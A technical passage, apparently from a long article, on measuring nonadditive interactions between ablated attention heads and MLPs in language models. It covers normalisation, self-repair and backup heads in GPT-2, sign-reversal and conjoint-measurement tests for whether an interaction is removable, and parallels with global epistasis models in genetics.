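| | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | D(A) + D(B) | D(AB) | Joint ÷ summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
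| s | 6 | 4 | 2 | | | |
| Length of the stream | 10 | 8.94 | 8.25 | | | |
| Margin with the length held at 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Actual margin | 6 | 4.47 | 2.43 | 3.06 | 3.57 | 1.17 |

Removing both heads does 17% more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, even though neither head affects the other and no later layer responds to their removal. The difference comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head shrinks the stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever is left. This offsets about a quarter of the loss from the first removal, but it offsets less of the loss from the second because there is less left to enlarge.

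Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula that separates the two effects. If ablation changes the divisor from σ to σ′, then

change in margin = (σ/σ′ − 1) × intact margin + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect.

They give it for the logit of the right answer, but it applies equally to a difference of logits. For the first removal above, σ/σ′ is 1.118. The first term adds 0.71 to the margin and the second subtracts 2.24, a net fall of 1.53. Because the first term scales with the whole margin, a small change in the divisor can offset much of the effect of removing one head.

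To see how often the divisor shrinks, Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. They explain that useful components tend to push the stream in similar directions, so removing one shortens it. Across several models, they estimate that the change in the divisor restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They warn that this figure is only indicative, because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

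Normalisation can also make the joint damage smaller than the sum of the individual damages. Suppose that each head in the example also cancels 2 units of the stream's component at right angles to the margin direction. Removing one head then lengthens that component from 8 to 10, and removing both lengthens it to 12. The margin falls from 6 to 3.71 with one head removed and to 1.64 with both removed, so the joint damage is 0.95 of the sum.

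### Later components that read both heads

If σ is held fixed, the interaction in the margin is the sum of the interactions in each component's direct effect. Components before A or B, or alongside the later of the two, contribute nothing to this sum, which leaves two cases.

In the first case, A feeds B. Suppose B contributes 2 to the margin in the intact model but only 0.5 once A is removed. Removing A alone then lowers the margin by A's own direct effect plus 1.5, and removing B alone lowers it by 2. The sum of these two drops counts the 1.5 twice, but the joint ablation removes it only once, so I(A,B) is −1.5. This may explain why every pairing of GPT-2's S-inhibition heads with the heads that feed them gave subadditive damage.

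In the second case, a later head or MLP reads the outputs of both A and B. Let the two direct effects be a and b, and let h(x) be the amount that the later component adds to the margin when the earlier heads' contributions fall by x. The damage from a loss of x is x − h(x), and so

I(A,B) = h(a) + h(b) − h(a + b).

Here are four possible responses when a and b are both 2:

| Response of the later component | h(2) | h(4) | Damage from one removal | Damage from both | Joint ÷ summed |
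|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Makes up 70% of any loss | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Makes up any loss, to a limit of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Makes up only losses beyond the first 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a component that compensates for a constant share of any loss hides most of the damage but leaves it exactly additive. Self-repair therefore doesn't by itself imply an interaction between the heads whose loss it repairs. It produces one only if the compensating response is nonlinear in the amount lost. Attention and MLP layers are both nonlinear, so some departure from additivity is likely, but its sign depends on the shape of the response.

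The logit difference also has a soft floor near zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that indiscriminate damage pushes a model towards giving all answers similar scores, which moves the logit difference towards zero from either side. If ablating either of two heads destroys the model's ability to tell the names apart, each ablation alone brings the difference close to zero, and ablating both may lower it little further. The damage is then strongly subadditive, even if the two heads had unrelated roles.

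### Early studies of self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on another prompt and recalculated every other layer's direct effect. They found two kinds of compensation. A later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Some late MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less.

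These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues used a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

They also describe the effects as approximately linear. If the layers responded in proportion to the loss, as in the second row of the table, the damage from removing two early components would be additive. Their study can't confirm this because they ablated layers one at a time.

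Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. A constant 70% may therefore be a poor estimate for many individual predictions, even if it is correct on average.

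Part of the repair came from what they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Removing the neuron alone raises the logit by 0.7x, and removing both lowers it by 0.3x. Counting drops in the logit as positive, the interaction between the head and the neuron is 0.3x − 0.3x + 0.7x = +0.7x, which is large even though every response is linear.

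In most cases, a few neurons accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of instances. But the neurons involved varied by prompt, which makes it hard to assign the interaction to a fixed pair of components.

Rushing and Nanda think some self-repair may be an uninteresting result of putting the model into a state that no input could produce. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

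### The name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation, their method for finding backup heads, mainly on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. They used zero ablation on 96 prompts at a time, all from one template, and averaged the results over four sets of prompts. The intact margin was 2.57. (Wang and colleagues reported 3.56, presumably in large part because they used different prompts.)

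| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head damages | Joint damage | Joint ÷ summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The ratio of 1.9 is the joint damage divided by the summed damage from 11 single ablations. If the name movers and the backups are instead treated as two groups, the summed damage is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58, the interaction is +0.72 and the ratio is 2.2. Removing the backups does 0.30 of damage in the intact model and 1.02 once the name movers are gone.

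The effects of ablating only the three name movers are close to additive, even though the model compensates for nearly all of their loss. Compensation proportional to the loss would produce roughly this result. The strong interaction appears only when the experimenter also ablates the repairing heads.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group contributed directly to the margin. The "everything else" row below is the margin minus the heads' contributions.

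| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backups' contribution almost triples, but this accounts for slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution to the right answer changes from negative to positive. The negative name movers probably explain some of this change, because they may suppress the right name less when the name movers have not already promoted it. Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution rose most. Normalisation could also account for part of the changes, since each column uses its own run's divisor.

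A larger contribution from the backups doesn't prove that their response protects the margin, because other components might have compensated without it. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups kept their normal contribution but could not respond. The margin fell to about 1.72, which is 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. Without that response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the margin by about 0.85 instead of 0.28.

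Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Freezing eight heads chosen by AtP\*, a gradient-based method, caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup head. A large loss in this test is evidence that the frozen heads were responding to the ablation in a way that affected the output, but it doesn't show that they were backup name movers.

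### Partial removal

Zero ablation might have created the interaction by putting the model in an unnatural state, so Gong and colleagues also scaled the name movers' outputs down gradually. The margins in this experiment differ slightly from those above.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Margin | Average damage from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
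| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

A backup's importance increased by about 0.014 with each quarter removed, while the effect of removing random heads stayed close to zero throughout. The interaction therefore appears even after a mild intervention and grows steadily, as it would if the margin contained a term proportional to the product of the two groups' activity. This makes it less likely that the result is only a side effect of switching heads off completely.

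### Scoring growth by difference or by ratio

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed. They measured each effect as the squared size of the change in the logits, using the matrix F from the previous section, and averaged it over prompts. A head's score is its effect with the name movers removed minus its effect with them present. They then used AUC to measure how well this score separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, and guessing gives 0.5.

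| Score used to rank heads | AUC | Known backups in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 of 8 |
| Effect with the name movers gone | 0.758 | 3.0 of 8 |
| Second effect minus the first | 0.941 | 6.2 of 8 |
| Second effect divided by the first | 0.984 | 8.0 of 8 |

Comparing the two states by either difference or ratio works much better than looking at one state, but the two scores don't always agree. A head whose effect grows from 0.100 to 0.150 scores higher on the difference than one whose effect grows from 0.001 to 0.020, but lower on the ratio. Ranking heads by the ratio is equivalent to ranking them by the difference between logarithms, so choosing between the two scores is another choice of scale. The ratio found more of the known backups, though the gap in AUC was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Gong and colleagues nevertheless kept the difference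 as their main score, partly because a ratio is unstable when a head's intact effect is near zero.

Their other reason is that the change in a head's effect on the logits exactly equals the sum of that head's interactions with every subset of the removed heads. With three name movers, the sum includes three pairwise interactions, three between the head and two name movers, and one between the head and all three. The +0.72 between the groups also combines interactions of many orders, so one can't divide it among pairs of heads without further measurements. Higher-order interactions may matter little for finding backups, since a score built from the pairwise interactions alone had an AUC of 0.927.

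The ranking also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and effect on the output distribution. When they ablated the 16 closest matches instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Ablating other heads with a similar effect therefore doesn't trigger the same backup heads.

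They also used the difference score to test normalisation, repeating the ablations with the divisor of every normalisation layer held at its intact value. The known backups kept 81% of their growth, so changes in the divisors can't be the main source of that growth on this score. The AUC rose to 0.983 because the growth of other heads fell. The same control might not preserve 81% of the +0.72, because the difference score covers the whole vocabulary, and for every known backup less than 1% of the measured effect lay in the direction that separates the two names.

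Of the circuits Gong and colleagues studied, only GPT-2's indirect object circuit had documented backup heads. For other circuits and prompts, they compared each head's growth with the loss from freezing that head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. The large interaction between the name movers and their backups is therefore well supported, but it is weak evidence about how common such interactions are.

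### The same interaction in probability

The four margins for the two groups also illustrate how a real interaction combines with the curvature of the probability scale. The last column below shows the probability the right name would have if the two names were the only possible answers and every prompt had the average margin.

| Heads removed | Margin | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
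| None | 2.57 | 0.929 |
| 3 name movers | 2.29 | 0.908 |
| 8 backups | 2.27 | 0.906 |
| All 11 | 1.27 | 0.781 |

In probability, the separate damages are 0.021 and 0.023 and the joint damage is 0.148, so the ratio of joint to summed damage is about 3.4, compared with about 2.2 in the margin. If the two groups had been additive in the margin, removing all 11 heads would have left a margin of 1.99. The ratio in probability would then have been only 1.13, and the interaction would have been about 0.006 instead of the 0.105 in the table. Nearly all of the interaction in probability therefore depends on the interaction in the logits, although the conversion to probability makes the ratio considerably larger.

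These values come from average margins rather than individual prompts and leave out every token except the two names, so they are not GPT-2's mean probabilities.

### Interactions across layers

Backup heads are one way for a later component to respond to an earlier one. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives a formula that covers any two components in different layers. Let H(t₁, t₂) be the margin when a researcher has removed a fraction t₁ of the earlier component and a fraction t₂ of the later one. In the notation used here,

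I = −∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²H/∂t₁∂t₂ dt₁ dt₂.

The derivative inside the integral measures how much the effect of removing slightly more of one component depends on how much of the other has already been removed. The formula is exact and has the same form as the curvature rule for a rescaled outcome, but here the curvature comes from the network. Removing the earlier component changes the stream that the later one reads, so removing the later one then takes away a different output.

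Khemais measured such interactions in five small four-layer transformers trained to look up values in short lists. These models have no final normalisation, so the margin is an exactly linear function of the final stream, and any failure of additivity must come from the layers.

For 18 sets of components that spanned two or more layers, Khemais compared the measured result of ablation with a prediction that held all other components' outputs fixed. The median gap was 0.30 logits. The gap is the sum of the prediction's errors when each layer's components are ablated alone and a remainder, which is the interaction between layers with its sign reversed. The median remainder was 0.59 logits, about twice the median gap, because the two parts often partly cancelled. A prediction based on direct effects can therefore be close to the true joint damage even when the components interact strongly.

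Khemais also looked for interactions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model trained on ordinary text. For each of five pairs of names, a search over all 336 heads and 28 MLPs found a circuit of up to six components that together carried the model's choice of indirect object. Three circuits included both a head and an MLP. In each of those three, Khemais zeroed the first head and the first MLP the search found, separately and together.

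| Names | Size of the interaction ÷ summed sizes of the separate effects |
|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.066 |

In these three cases, adding the separate logit effects would give a joint effect that is wrong by 7% to 33% of their combined size. That error is tolerable for many purposes, so the results give qualified support to the claim about additive logits. However, they cover only three pairs of components, one for each pair of names, and no pair consists of two heads.

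Khemais found no way to predict these interactions from the separate damages. Khemais did derive an upper limit on how strongly a single attention head's output can respond to a change at one earlier position. The limit held at all 12 places tested, but it was 12 to 111 times the estimated response and was not extended across several layers, so it gives no practical limit on the size of an interaction.

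The sign is no easier to predict. Even when removing either of two components hurts, removing both need not do superadditive damage. With Sarah and Tom, both removals lowered the margin, but the interaction was −0.117. Khemais gives a structural reason to expect such exceptions. The sign depends on how the earlier ablation alters the stream that reaches the later component and on how that component responds to the alteration, and neither can be determined from the separate damages.

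## Testing whether any change of scale removes an interaction

An interaction in the logits comes from the network, but the effects of the two heads might still add on another scale. Certain patterns in the ablation runs rule out additivity on every strictly increasing scale, so a researcher can recognise them without first deciding which scale is right.

### Sign reversal

If ablating a component lowers performance in one state of the model and raises it in another, no increasing transformation of the metric can make the effects additive, as proved earlier. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found several such reversals in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of an ordinary prompt and a corrupted one with the same template but new names, none of them repeated. They ablated a head by replacing its output with the one from the corrupted prompt, and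 measured every effect in logit difference.

The largest reversal involves the 118 heads outside the circuit.

| Heads ablated | Fall in mean logit difference |
|---|---|
| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating the outside heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so the interaction is −2.52. If the intact margin was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, ablating the circuit would leave the margin near −1.2, and ablating the outside heads as well would bring it near zero. The outside heads would then account for most of the circuit-ablated model's preference for the wrong name.

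The effects of ablating two single heads also change sign when the three name movers are ablated. Head 11.2, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a backup, writes in the direction of the subject's name. Ablating it raises the intact model's margin by 0.36 but lowers the margin by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. For the negative name mover 10.7, the effect goes from +1.25 to −0.27. Sampling noise doesn't explain the reversal for 11.2, because the loss would still be at least 0.16 even if the errors in its intact effect (±0.033) and its interaction with the name movers (±0.044) both pointed the same way. Since these effects change sign, no increasing function of the mean margins makes them additive.

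In most of the circuit's known interactions, neither head's effect changes sign when the other head is removed. On the published averages, this holds for all 36 subadditive pairings between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them, and for the S-inhibition heads' eight superadditive pairings with the negative name movers. The strongest subadditive interaction is between head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating them separately reduces performance by 1.21 and 1.08, and ablating both reduces it by 1.79. For each of the 44 pairs, some increasing scale would make the effects additive.

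The same is true of an example from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second MLP layer lowers the margin by 0.374, ablating the third by 0.517, and ablating both by 1.107. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the two layers' functions overlap. They may be right, but sign reversal can't confirm it.

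### Pure effects and interactions with the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan and colleagues are mainly interested in the interaction between a head and everything that bypasses it. Let Y(x, h) be the margin when the model runs on prompt x while one head has its output from prompt h, with c for the clean prompt and k for the corrupted one. Then

pure effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k),

patching effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k).

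The pure effect is the gain from restoring the head's clean output in a corrupted run, and the patching effect is the loss from corrupting its output in a clean run. The patching effect equals the pure effect plus an interaction. Researchers usually report only the patching effect as the head's contribution, so the reported contribution includes the interaction.

| Head | Pure effect | Interaction | Patching effect |
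|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | −0.142 | +0.322 | +0.181 |
| 4.11 (previous token) | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |

For head 9.9, the interaction cancels almost 90% of the pure effect but doesn't change its sign, so an increasing transformation could remove the interaction. For heads 9.6 and 0.1, the sign does change. Restoring 9.6 in a corrupted run helps, and so does corrupting it in a clean run, perhaps because other heads overcompensate for its loss. The sign changes for six of the circuit's 26 heads with both 95% intervals excluding zero, although the pure effect of one, 8.6, is only −0.021 ± 0.020.

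The study also derives a formula for the size of this interaction. Let δ_M be the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts, δ_B the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the outcome metric as a function of the residual stream the head writes to. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature of Ψ in that region.

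The bound explains why similar prompts give small interactions. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, ranking heads by pure effect or by patching effect gives nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.919). With three unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. The formula also explains why interactions are rare in models that the program Tracr compiles from code. These models store each variable in its own part of the stream, so effects usually add. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was below 0.00001.

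But the Hessian combines the curvature of the network with that of the metric. If a researcher replaces Ψ by an increasing function f(Ψ), the chain rule gives

∇²f(Ψ) = f′·∇²Ψ + f″·∇Ψ∇Ψᵀ.

The second term is the curvature rule from the section on probability, written for the whole residual stream. It can be nonzero even when Ψ is linear, so a large Hessian is not evidence that an interaction would survive a change of scale, but a reversal of sign is.

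### Why averages need care

The published reversals are in mean margins. Mean probability may not reverse in the same cases, because averaging the margins and then converting to a probability can give a different result from converting each margin first and then averaging. In the next table, A and B are two heads, and each prompt has only two possible answers.

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
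|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, easy prompt | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Margin, hard prompt | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mean margin | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean probability | 0.749 | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.536 |

Removing A raises the mean margin when B is present and lowers it when B is gone. But it lowers the mean probability in both cases, because the large margin gain on the easy prompt barely raises a probability that is already close to 1. A change of scale can remove the interaction in mean probability but not the one in mean margin.

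This couldn't happen if the reversal held on every prompt, because an increasing function would preserve both signs on each prompt and the averages would reverse too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating all heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, so the outside heads were harmful there once the circuit was ablated. They don't report how many of those pairs had helpful outside heads while the circuit was intact, and the remaining 140 pairs could in principle dominate an average of probabilities. Even a reversal on every prompt would guarantee that the averages reverse only for increasing functions of the margin. The probability of "Mary" among all tokens also depends on other logits, so a researcher would have to check the signs of the effects on that probability separately.

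The argument doesn't apply to KL divergence, which isn't an increasing function of the margin. Suppose a model with two possible answers has a margin of 1 when intact, removing the name movers lowers the margin to 0.5, and head 11.2 has the effects given above.

| | Intact | 11.2 removed | Name movers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.059 |

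In the margin, removing 11.2 helps and then hurts. In KL divergence it counts as damage both times, so the reversal has disappeared.

If a head has almost no effect in either state, its two measured effects will often have opposite signs by chance, and a search over 144 heads will turn up many such cases. Both effects therefore need confidence intervals that exclude zero, preferably computed on prompts not used in the search.

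### Exact dormancy

A change of scale also cannot remove an interaction if ablating head A does nothing while head B is present but changes the outcome once B is ablated (see the section on scales). This test would suit a pure backup head, which should be idle until the heads it replaces are ablated.

The trouble is the word "nothing". Let the margin be 3 when intact, 2.999 without A, 2 without B and 1 without both. To make these effects additive, g has to stretch the gap between 2.999 and 3 until it is as large as the gap between 1 and 2. Such a function is strictly increasing, so the interaction is removable, although the scale must be 1,000 times as steep in one place as in another. In general, additivity requires

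g(Y(∅)) − g(Y(A)) = g(Y(B)) − g(Y(AB)),

so the average slope of g over the first gap must be [D(AB) − D(B)] / D(A) times its average slope over the second.

That ratio is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about dormancy. Ablating the name movers increases the effect of backup head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, so a scale that removes the interaction would have to be about six times as steep near the intact margin as at lower margins. Log-probability instead flattens as the margin rises, and so does probability once the right answer is more likely than not. The interaction is removable in principle, but switching to either of these outcomes would make it larger.

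Previous token head 4.11 is the closest to dormant in the table of pure effects. Because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for the circuit to detect, restoring this head's clean output changes the margin by only 0.001 ± 0.003. In a clean run, the same head's effect is 0.451. Even at the upper end of the interval, a scale that made the two effects equal would need slopes that differed by a factor of more than 100. Such a scale is logically possible but implausible, since nobody would propose it except to remove the interaction.

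An average of zero can also hide effects on individual prompts. Duplicate token head 3.0 has a pure effect of 0.000 ± 0.009. With 1,000 pairs, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 between pairs, so the head usually has some effect on a given prompt, but the positive and negative effects cancel in the average. They might not cancel if probabilities were averaged instead of margins. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than its mean.

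A component can also become dormant when another is ablated. Ablating induction head 5.8 reduces performance by 0.106 in the intact model but by only about 0.019 after head 8.6 is ablated. If the true value of this second effect were exactly zero, no change of scale could remove the interaction, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it is zero or just small.

### Matched pairs

Both patterns so far come from the four runs of a single pair. Comparing two pairs can reveal interactions that neither pair reveals alone. Suppose that both pairs start from the same intact margin and have the same two single damages, but that their joint damages differ. Then no common increasing transformation makes both pairs additive:

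1. If g made both additive, each pair would satisfy g(Y(AB)) = g(Y(A)) + g(Y(B)) − g(Y(∅)), and the right-hand side is the same for both.
2. So g(Y(AB)) would be the same for both, and because g is strictly increasing, Y(AB) would be too, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, suppose the intact margin is 4 and ablating any one component lowers it to 3. Ablating both components lowers it to 2 in one pair and to 1 in another. The first pair is additive in the margin. A scale that compressed the range from 3 to 1 enough to make the second pair additive would make the first subadditive.

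Exact matches are rare, but the same reasoning works with inequalities. Consider two pairs, A and B, where each single ablation in A leaves the margin at least as low as its counterpart in B, and at least one leaves it lower. If both pairs are additive on some scale, A's joint ablation must also leave a lower margin than B's.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues published enough figures to apply this test to two backup heads, each paired with name mover 9.9. All the runs use the same prompts, so the intact margin and the damage from ablating 9.9 are the same for both pairs. The joint damages below are calculated from the study's figures for the interactions and for the damage from ablating each head alone.

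| | 10.1 with 9.9 | 10.2 with 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the backup head alone | 0.110 | 0.052 |
| Damage from 9.9 alone | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Interaction | +0.008 | +0.146 |
| Joint damage | 0.412 | 0.492 |

Ablating head 10.1 does more damage than ablating 10.2, but less when 9.9 is also ablated. Because of this reversal, no single increasing function of the mean margin can remove both heads' interactions with 9.9, although a separate function could remove each one, since every effect keeps its sign. If the published errors were independent, the gap of 0.080 between the joint damages would have a 95% interval of about ±0.03. The errors aren't independent, because they come from the same prompts. The contrast was also found by looking through a table of eight backup heads, so a fair test would repeat it on new prompts.

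An experiment designed for this test could avoid most of these difficulties by working one prompt at a time. Every pair of heads would share exactly the same intact margin, and repeated runs would give the same result apart from rounding, so there would be no sampling error. GPT-2 small needs 144 single ablations and 10,296 joint ones for each prompt. The researcher would look for pairs whose single ablations match or are ordered as above, and count how often their joint damages break the rule. To compare averages over prompts instead, the researcher would need to choose the matches on half of the prompts and measure the joint damages on the other half, because pairs that match by chance will match less closely on new data.

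A violation shows that at least one of the two pairs interacts on any scale applied to both, but not which one. Here 10.2 seems more likely to interact, because 10.1 is nearly additive in logits, but that inference again depends on the argument for using logits. As with sign reversal, the result applies only to scales that are functions of the outcome the researcher matched.

### Graded ablation

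Ablating two heads by degrees provides more comparisons. The theory of additive conjoint measurement states when the order of outcomes is enough to show that two factors add on some scale. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published it in 1964, and the economist Gérard Debreu had reached it independently in 1960. *The monotonic linear model* (2024), a paper on testing for removable interactions, traces Loftus's distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable interactions to this theory.

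Suppose a researcher ablates A to three degrees, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and B to three degrees, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and records the margin in all nine combinations. Additivity on some increasing scale first requires the three degrees of A to have the same order at every degree of B, and the reverse. This is the requirement that signs don't reverse. It also requires what the theory calls double cancellation:

if Y(a₁,b₂) ≥ Y(a₂,b₁) and Y(a₂,b₃) ≥ Y(a₃,b₂), then Y(a₁,b₃) ≥ Y(a₃,b₁).

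Loftus's three-by-three table of response probabilities violates this condition. Larger tables have to satisfy longer conditions of the same kind. A computer can test a table without listing these conditions by using linear programming to search for row and column values whose sums reproduce the order of all the cells.

This test adds nothing to checking for consistent signs and order unless both heads have at least three levels. If one head is only present or absent, consistent signs and order always permit an additive scale, because one can stretch the scale until the outcomes with and without that head differ by a constant amount. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers gradually, with each backup head either present or absent, so a change of scale could in principle remove the steady growth they found in the backups' importance.

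Conjoint measurement uses only order, which makes it general but also fragile, since a small error can reverse two close outcomes. A test that Tukey designed for two-way tables uses the sizes as well. It fits

Y(i,j) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + c·αᵢβⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean and αᵢ and βⱼ are the average effects of row i and column j, and asks whether c is zero. Because c is one number, people call it the one-degree-of-freedom test. By the curvature rule, a curved scale creates a product term of just this kind.

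The two invented heads from the first section each contribute 2.5 to a margin of 4. If a researcher removes 0%, 50% or 100% of each head, the nine resulting margins are exactly additive but the nine probabilities are not. The single product term accounts for about 91% of the nonadditive variation in the probabilities. A significant c is therefore a reason to suspect that the scale produced the interaction, and the variation that the product term doesn't explain is more interesting evidence of joint computation. In a two-by-two table, one product term fits any interaction perfectly, so there is no unexplained variation to examine.

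### Fitting one curve to many ablations

Geneticists have extended this idea to many factors at once. They measure a trait of an organism or protein under every combination of several mutations, and they call an interaction between mutations epistasis. In a global epistasis model, the effects of mutations add up on a hidden scale, and a single curve converts the total into the trait. Whatever the curve can't explain counts as interaction between particular mutations.

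Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, set out a simple version. They first average each mutation's effect over all combinations of the others and add these averages to get a predicted value P_add for each combination. They then plot the observed values against the predictions. A curved scale bends the whole cloud of points, while specific interactions scatter points around the bend. To describe the bend they fit a power function,

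P_obs = [(P_add + A)^λ − 1] / [λ·G^(λ−1)] + B,

where A, B and λ are fitted and G is the geometric mean of P_add + A. Finally, they reverse the fitted function to straighten the data and measure the interactions that remain.

In a simulation with five purely additive mutations and a mildly saturating curve, an analysis that ignored the curve found interactions among as many as four mutations. When the simulation also contained real interactions, estimates made after straightening the curve had an R² of 0.928 with the true values, compared with 0.242 for estimates made without straightening.

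Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven experimental data sets with five or six mutations each. Five had curved scales. In one of these, on an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, two large pairwise interactions nearly vanished after they straightened the scale, and six of the 27 interaction terms changed sign. The original researchers had converted ranked resistance measurements into fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution, and the fitted curve recovered that exponential, so much of the apparent interaction had come from the conversion. But all seven data sets still had significant interactions among three or more mutations, which accounted for 12.7% of the variation on average and 31.0% at most.

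*Inferring the shape of global epistasis* (Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin, 2018) replaced the power function with flexible increasing curves and fitted them to data on three proteins. All three had strongly curved scales. In some, the curve and additive effects explained virtually all of the measured variation, while others also had substantial specific interactions. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai, 2023) avoids fitting a curve by training a model to predict which of two variants scores higher. An increasing transformation never changes that order, so the shape of the curve doesn't affect the training.

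An ablation experiment could use the same procedure with heads in place of mutations. Six heads give 64 combinations, so each prompt needs 64 runs. The researcher would average each head's effect over the states of the other five, fit one increasing curve to the 64 margins, and examine the scatter. A pair of heads that departs from the curve in the same direction, whichever of the other four are ablated, would be a good candidate for a specific interaction. Matched pairs use the same principle, because their two joint damages differ when any common curve would make them equal.

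### When the curve absorbs a real interaction

Correcting the scale with a flexible curve can remove real interactions. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, simulated 12 mutations with additive effects and four pairwise interactions, but no curved scale. When they plotted the simulated values against an additive prediction, the points bent noticeably. A researcher could easily have mistaken this bend for a limit of the measuring instrument and, by correcting for it, removed part of the four real interactions. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, argue that smooth overall patterns arise generically when many specific interactions are present. Real data don't always show whether a pattern comes from specific interactions or a global curve. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness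 landscape and boost evolvability*, models based on each fit the same measurements well.

Sailer and Harms concede that a more complicated curve moves more variation from interaction to scale, and that a sufficiently elaborate polynomial would leave no interaction at all. They recommend the simplest curve that fits, chosen by standard statistical criteria and by checking that the scatter around it looks random. Another option is to estimate the curve and the specific interactions together. *MoCHI* reports that its software could separate the two in data on 3,072 variants of a human gene segment. That data set covers many combinations, and success there doesn't guarantee success in others.

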